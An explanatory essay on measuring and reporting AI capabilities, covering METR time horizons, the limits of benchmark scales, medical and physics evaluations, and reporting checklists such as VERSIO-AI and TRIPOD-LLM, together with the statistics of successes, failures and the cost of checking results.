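In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. METR's researchers had listed 16 ways real tasks are "messier" than their test tasks, such as limited resources or serious consequences for a single mistake. No model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks that should have been the headline result.

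He also criticises the human times. METR used only about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people from its employees' professional networks, and paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. If they did, the horizons are too long. But METR also paid bonuses for success and for being the fastest. The speed bonus was an hour's pay for every hour that people took on average, so someone who expected to win it would lose money by working slowly. METR also ignores failed human attempts, which can make difficult tasks look quicker than they are and so biases the horizons downwards. ErnestScribbler found that including the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

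Witkin's point about messy tasks is stronger, and METR largely agrees with it. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. But the 30% figure comes from models available in March 2025, so it doesn't measure how well current models handle messy tasks.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses newer evidence from inside AI companies. He estimates that AI completed 80% of real research tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmarks were about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

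Part of this gap comes from comparing different people. METR times skilled professionals who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. An expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. If the times at Google and OpenAI are for such experts, and they are a full ten times faster, benchmarks overstate the length of task AI can complete by a factor of only three or four.

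The gap also depends on the success rate chosen. The table shows METR's equation fitted to OpenAI's success rates, with the two groups of tasks treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The last two columns are rough estimates.

| 2026 | Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

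The 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in the data, so they are the least certain, although the October one matches Naam's. By this estimate, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. Naam concludes from the 80% horizon that real ability is growing much more slowly than forecasters expected. In the same data, agents also got much better at long tasks, but they seem to have improved less at avoiding the failures that affect even short ones, such as misunderstanding a request.

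These success rates also depend on which tasks people choose to give the agents. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have started giving the agents different tasks as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if those tasks were harder, and overstate it if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit an agent.

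A task can be worth giving to an agent even if the agent often fails to finish it alone. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes ten minutes. If the person does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails, they spend an average of 107 minutes instead of 180. The saving shrinks if failures are hard to spot. Work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

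METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests AI is helping substantially with the company's own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending explains much of it. Because the 1.9 figure is calculated from benchmark scores, it can't show whether benchmarks reflect real work.

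Naam has good evidence that people shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the amount of ordinary work they can safely hand over. His evidence doesn't show that progress in real work is slow, because the pace depends on how reliable the work has to be and which tasks people delegate.

### Why a higher score doesn't show how much better a model is

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can rank AI systems but can't show how far apart they are. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call that student 50% better, because the ratio of their scores depends on how hard the questions were.

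To compare the sizes of two improvements, people need an interval scale, on which equal steps always mean equal amounts. Celsius is an example, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. To say that one thing is twice another, they also need a true zero. Celsius has none, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, which are equal units that start from zero, but those hours measure the task and not the AI's ability. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Lewis argues that assuming ability rises in proportion to hours is strange, because it would mean AI improved more in those two and a half months than in its entire history before them.

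Counting doublings instead doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The choice of scale can make the same progress look tiny or enormous. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A rise from 150 to 160 is an increase of about 7% in the index score and, by this rule, a fourfold increase in the horizon. Epoch set the zero of its index arbitrarily, so the 7% is meaningless. The fourfold increase is meaningful for software tasks, but it doesn't mean the model is four times as capable.

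Lewis also suggests that nobody may ever find a proper scale for general ability. People can make many decisions without one. For example, a company choosing a model for its accounts needs to know how many of its invoices each model would get wrong, and it can count those without measuring how much more intelligent one model is than the other.

### Diagnosis, voting and physics

A question's difficulty for people is also a poor guide to how well AI will answer it. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist doctors. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and doctors with reference materials were right 36% of the time.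 On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

The system's lead was therefore 47 percentage points on the very hard cases and 33 on the more typical ones. In practice, a generalist would send many of the very hard cases to a specialist, so 36% doesn't show how often patients with those illnesses get the right diagnosis. A simulation also provides any information it has when asked, while real patients may leave out important symptoms, as people using medical chatbots often did. The study is strong evidence that AI can choose tests and interpret the results, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a clinic.

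Questions about how and when to vote are far easier for people, who can look up the answer on an official website. Yet in the voting test that NPR reported, a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Voting rules differ from place to place and change between elections, so a model that relies on its training can easily give an outdated answer. The dispute over which interface the testers used for Claude doesn't affect the results for Copilot. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's election answers.

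In physics, the best models now solve most textbook-style and research-level problems that have a definite answer. But as Ansari and colleagues point out, physicists also have to decide what to include in a model of the world and which assumptions to make. When Ansari and colleagues repaired a question by adding a missing assumption, the AI no longer had to choose it.

A physicist working on an open problem has to make that choice, and may need an experiment to find out whether it was right. No program can confirm a new theory of dark matter the way Lean confirms a proof. This is a reason to expect slower progress on open problems in physics than in mathematics, and a reason not to treat a high score on physics questions as evidence that AI can solve open problems. When an open problem mainly requires a long calculation, the recent results in mathematics are a better guide.

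### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Even an accurate estimate of what AI can do may lead to a bad forecast about jobs. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within about five years computers would read medical scans better than people and that radiologists would no longer be needed. Townhall quotes a June 2026 interview in which he gives two reasons he was wrong.

One is that cheaper scans lead to more scans. If AI lets a radiologist read twice as many scans in a day, and hospitals then order twice as many, they will need as many radiologists as before. The other is that Hinton misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of it on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. "I didn't know enough about radiologists and what they do," he said.

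METR gives similar reasons why an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't mean that AI could replace everyone who works an eight-hour day. Most jobs involve other people, knowledge of what happened before, and results that no program can score.

Hinton still thinks he was partly right about the task itself. He says AI is now taking over the work of interpreting scans, and that regulators have approved about a hundred systems for it. Someone who sees that hospitals still employ radiologists and concludes that AI can't read scans makes Hinton's mistake in reverse.

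## What an accurate account has to state

The claim "AI can read medical scans" doesn't tell anyone which system read them, what kind of scans they were, how often it was right or how radiologists do on the same scans. Readers have to guess, and they may guess too high or too low. Someone who makes a claim about what an AI system knows or can work out should specify:

- the exact model, and the date of the test
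- the configuration
- the kind of task, and how the testers chose the questions
- the success rate, and the number of attempts behind it
- who or what marked the answers, and how
- how people did on the same task, and who those people were
- how far the conclusion is meant to reach beyond the test.

A model's name may not be enough to identify what someone tested. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that different companies can run the same model with materially different results. One company may store the model's parameters less precisely to save memory, or limit how much text it can take in. The Network advises testers to compare a few early results with published scores to catch a faulty copy.

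A success rate also doesn't show how consistent a system is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a system with a 70% success rate might fail the same tasks every time or different ones on each run. Users can learn to avoid tasks that a system always fails, but they can't predict failures that change from run to run. The Princeton researchers therefore ran each task five times, and they recommend reporting how much the results vary.

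If an AI model marked the answers, readers need to know how often people agreed with it. The Network recommends comparing its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) adds that researchers should publish the prompt they gave the model.

The human comparison needs as much detail as the AI result. In Microsoft's diagnosis study, the doctors were generalists, so the result doesn't show how the system compares with specialists.

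For its June mathematics test, First Proof specified everything on the list except the human comparison, because nobody attempted the problems under the same conditions as the AI systems.

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor found that few papers describe the settings used. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that test a named language model on a practical task.

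| Item | What researchers should report | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact model version, as the provider labels it | Identify the model |
| 2 | Provider and method of access | Identify the model |
| 3 | Dates of access or testing | Identify the model |
| 4 | The model's tier within its family, and why they chose it | Put it in context |
| 5 | Whether the claim concerns the frontier, models in ordinary use or one tier | Put it in context |
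| 6 | Any comparison, with its type and version | Put it in context |
| 7 | Whether reasoning was on | Describe the configuration |
| 8 | Reasoning effort or budget | Describe the configuration |
| 9 | Tools and search | Describe the configuration |
| 10 | Harness, and whether the exchange had several turns | Describe the configuration |
| 11 | Prompting strategy | Describe the configuration |
| 12 | Sampling settings, and number of runs per question | Interpret the result |
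| 13 | Whether the conclusion fits the evidence, with suitable caveats | Interpret the result |

Gringras and Salahshoor call items 1, 5 and 7 the "Core 3" and propose that journals reject without peer review any paper that leaves one out. Item 7 applies only to models with a reasoning mode. Most papers could cover all three in about two sentences. Item 5 has to match the model tested, so a paper that tested GPT-5.4 mini would fail if it claimed to describe frontier AI.

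The checklist's separate specification has a different rule, under which journals would reject papers that omit item 1 or item 3. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two rules. There is a good case for requiring the date, because a company can change the model behind a product name such as "ChatGPT", and without a date nobody can work out later which model the researchers used. Editors can also check for a date more easily than they can judge whether a claim suits the model's tier.

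None of the 13 titles mentions how researchers chose the questions or marked the answers. A paper could therefore report everything in the table and still be as misleading as the original physics benchmarks, whose faulty answer keys and marking hid much of what the models could do.

### Other reporting standards

Most other standards cover a particular kind of study. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, covers clinical trials of AI and requires researchers to report the system's version, how people interacted with it and what errors it made. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CONSORT-AI was written for conventional AI, so it leaves out system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), the settings used to generate text and how the model was accessed.

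TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for health research with 19 main items and 50 sub-items, is closer to VERSIO-AI. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025) describes it as covering not only prediction models but also studies that evaluate language models or design prompts for them. The copy of the checklist in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2026) includes the model's name, its version, the last date of its training and how it generated the text. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore seem to overstate their case when they argue that TRIPOD-LLM mainly concerns prediction models and doesn't cover the details that determine which system a paper tested. VERSIO-AI's main advantage is that it lists reasoning mode, effort, tools and harness separately, so authors are less likely to forget them.

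*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) divides its checklist into requirements and recommendations. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), authors who rank models should explain how their choice of models and setup could have changed the ranking, and authors who project a trend should state what would prove them wrong. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, gives guidance on running a benchmark, from choosing it to reporting the results.

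Researchers may not follow a checklist even after it is published. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, examined 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. All named the model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version, 35.8% the date of access and 22.8% the number of attempts. Only 19.1% compared the model with people.

Reporting was no better in the five months after the TRIPOD-LLM checklist came out than before. The share of studies that published their full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. But researchers had probably finished many of the later studies before the checklist existed, so this is weak evidence that checklists don't work.

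Ko and colleagues reviewed 74 reports of randomised trials of generative AI in medicine, the latest from April 2026. Only 23% fully reported the AI's version. Full reporting also required details such as whether the version had changed during the trial, so some of the other reports may have named it. Only nine reports cited CONSORT-AI, and those often lacked major technical details too.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a version. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 96.9% stated the version, compared with 27.6% in radiology. Leading journals may be stricter, but the audits probably also counted different things. One reviewer might accept "GPT-4", while another would want the specific release.

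### What one success or one failure shows

One success under any set of conditions is enough to show that a model can solve a problem, provided that someone has verified the answer and ruled out that the model looked it up, guessed it or got it from the prompt. Saying that a model can't solve the problem means that it would fail under every reasonable set of conditions, and a single failure tests only one of them.

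A single success is very weak evidence of reliability. If a model succeeds on its only attempt, we can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is at least 5%. After ten successes in ten independent attempts, we can say that it is at least 74%. To show with the same confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, we would need 299 successes without a failure.

Reliability doesn't automatically improve with ability. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily, but the researchers' combined measure of consistency, robustness and ability to predict failure improved only slightly. They describe these findings as preliminary because they used few benchmarks. The models are also now at least a year old.

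After a failure, a tester should first check the question, the answer key and the marking, then read what the model wrote, since it may have refused, misread the instructions or put a correct answer in the wrong format. If none of these explains the failure, the tester should try better prompts, more reasoning and suitable tools.

Tuning the setup on the same questions used for the final score can inflate that score, so the International Network recommends dividing the questions into separate sets. Testers explore with two to five questions, use 70% to 80% of the total to tune the setup, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the score they report. These shares are a starting point, because a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

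A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when testers have checked the setup and tried carefully to elicit the ability. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it, and that a model without it would always fail the test. If the setup is so poor that a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, a failure raises the probability that the ability is missing from 50% to only 62.5%. If careful checking and elicitation reduce that 60% to 5%, a failure raises the probability to about 95%.

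*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for developers' reports on chemical and biological risks, applies this reasoning to whole tests. Developers must state whether a score could be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, they must also state which scores would count as such evidence and whether they decided this before running the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

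STREAM notes, as one example, that poor performance on a very easy test can clearly show that a model is weak at the ability it tests. However, the test has to be easy for models, not just for people.

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. He deliberately proposes no such rule for successes, because developers try to repeat them in each new generation of models.

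This is a good reason to expect a success to last, but it doesn't help someone who uses a cheaper model today. Reports of success should therefore also include the model and configuration.

### Two claims rewritten

Someone might write "AI cannot diagnose patients" after reading about the British study of people who used chatbots for medical advice. The sentence can be corrected in stages:

1. Name the models and the date: "In a study published in 2025, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ could not diagnose patients."
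2. Describe the task and the users: "In a study published in 2025, people who asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ about a described illness often failed to name a relevant condition."
3. Replace "often failed" with the success rate, which was below 34.5%.
4. Add the comparison with people who could use any source they liked, who did at least as well.
5. Add what the models did when researchers gave them the descriptions directly.

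An accurate account of one such result would read, "In a study published in 2025, people who asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ about a described illness named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using other sources. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. The study did not involve real patients or newer models."

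The second stage omits the word "cannot" because the study measured how well people did with a chatbot, not the limit of what AI can do. Microsoft's system has since diagnosed most of a set of very hard simulated cases, so "AI cannot diagnose simulated patients" would be false. Researchers have to test AI in clinics to find out how well it does with real patients, and they have begun to do so in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026).

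"AI has mastered physics" might come from the test in which GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems:

1. Name the model: "GPT-6 Astra has mastered physics."
2. Replace "physics" with the task: "GPT-6 Astra can do research calculations in theoretical physics."
3. Replace "can do" with the result: "GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics."
4. Add the configuration, the number of runs and what counted as correct.
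5. Add how long the work takes an expert, and what the test left out.

An accurate account of the result could read: "In a single run with OpenAI's Codex harness and web access, GPT-6 Astra gave the correct final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take an expert in the right area about a day or less. The test did not cover choosing a research question, deciding which assumptions to make or doing experiments."

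"Mastered" also implies reliability. A score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%, and that range applies only to similar problems.

The accurate versions are much longer, but a short headline can also be accurate. "GPT-6 Astra solves 49 of 50 physics calculations" gives the model, the task and the result in eight words. For the British study, a newspaper could write "Older chatbots did not help people identify illnesses".

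### The harm done by each error

Bowman argues that it can easily backfire when researchers worried about harmful AI emphasise its failures to discourage companies from using it. Suppose a company screens job applications with a model that saves time but discriminates against some applicants. If researchers say that language models don't understand language, the company, which can see that the model works for its purposes, has little reason to trust them. It may then ignore the same researchers when they correctly warn about discrimination, which harms the applicants rather than the company.

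He also argues that understating what AI can do leaves society unprepared. Governments and researchers need time to deal with the effects of more capable systems on medicine, law, education and surveillance, and they are unlikely to start early if experts tell them current systems hardly work.

Bowman doesn't cite a company that ignored a warning for this reason, so his point about credibility is plausible but unproven. Later events support his point about preparation. AI solved a Millennium problem decades earlier than most researchers had expected, and mathematicians had to start debating credit and explanation when AI was already producing proofs.

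Overestimating AI systems can lead people to use them recklessly. Bowman accepts that hype is a real problem and can encourage people to deploy systems in high-stakes settings where they do significant harm. A voter who trusts a chatbot because it is good at mathematics may miss a registration deadline. A company may let an agent act alone because it scored well on a benchmark, but the Princeton researchers point out that an agent's accuracy score drops by the same amount whether it formats a table wrongly or deletes a company's database.

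Which error is worse depends on the decision. When a developer is deciding whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, underestimating the model is more dangerous, because the developer may release it without enough protection. When a patient is deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice about a drug, overestimating the chatbot is more dangerous. People sometimes exaggerate as a precaution, but the same exaggeration can make someone else's decision less safe.

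### How the cost of checking changes the success rate needed

A system that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can cheaply find its right answers. When a check reliably separates right answers from wrong ones, the average cost of getting a right answer is:

cost per right answer = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / success rate

Suppose a system proves one conjecture in ten, each attempt costs $2, and checking a proof by computer costs 10 cents. A mathematician with many conjectures to settle would pay an average of $21 for each correct proof. If each check instead took an expert a day, at $800 a day, the average would be $8,020. The system is equally good in both cases, but it may not be worth using in the second.

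OpenAI's October release had a success rate of about this size but still included results on 372 open problems. Even with computer checking, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but only for the proofs that pass, not the thousands that fail.

If 1,000 people follow advice that nobody can check and that is right nine times in ten, about 100 of them will act on wrong advice without knowing it. Following such advice is worthwhile on average only if wrong advice does less than nine times as much harm as right advice does good. A restaurant recommendation easily meets that condition, but advice about the dose of a dangerous drug may not.

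An accurate account should also compare the advice with what people would do without it. For someone who can't reach a doctor and would otherwise guess, advice that is right 90% of the time could be a great improvement, unless its errors are much more harmful than the person's own would be.

The Princeton researchers suggest that 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person works with the system, but not when the system works alone. That is true only if the person can recognise the errors. In the test with DeepSeek R1's answers to engineering exam problems, participants who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. If people reviewed a system with 90% accuracy at those rates, about 9% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, compared with 10% without review. They would also reject 36 of the 90 right answers in every 100. A company that relies on human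 review for safety should therefore report how many of the system's errors its reviewers catch.
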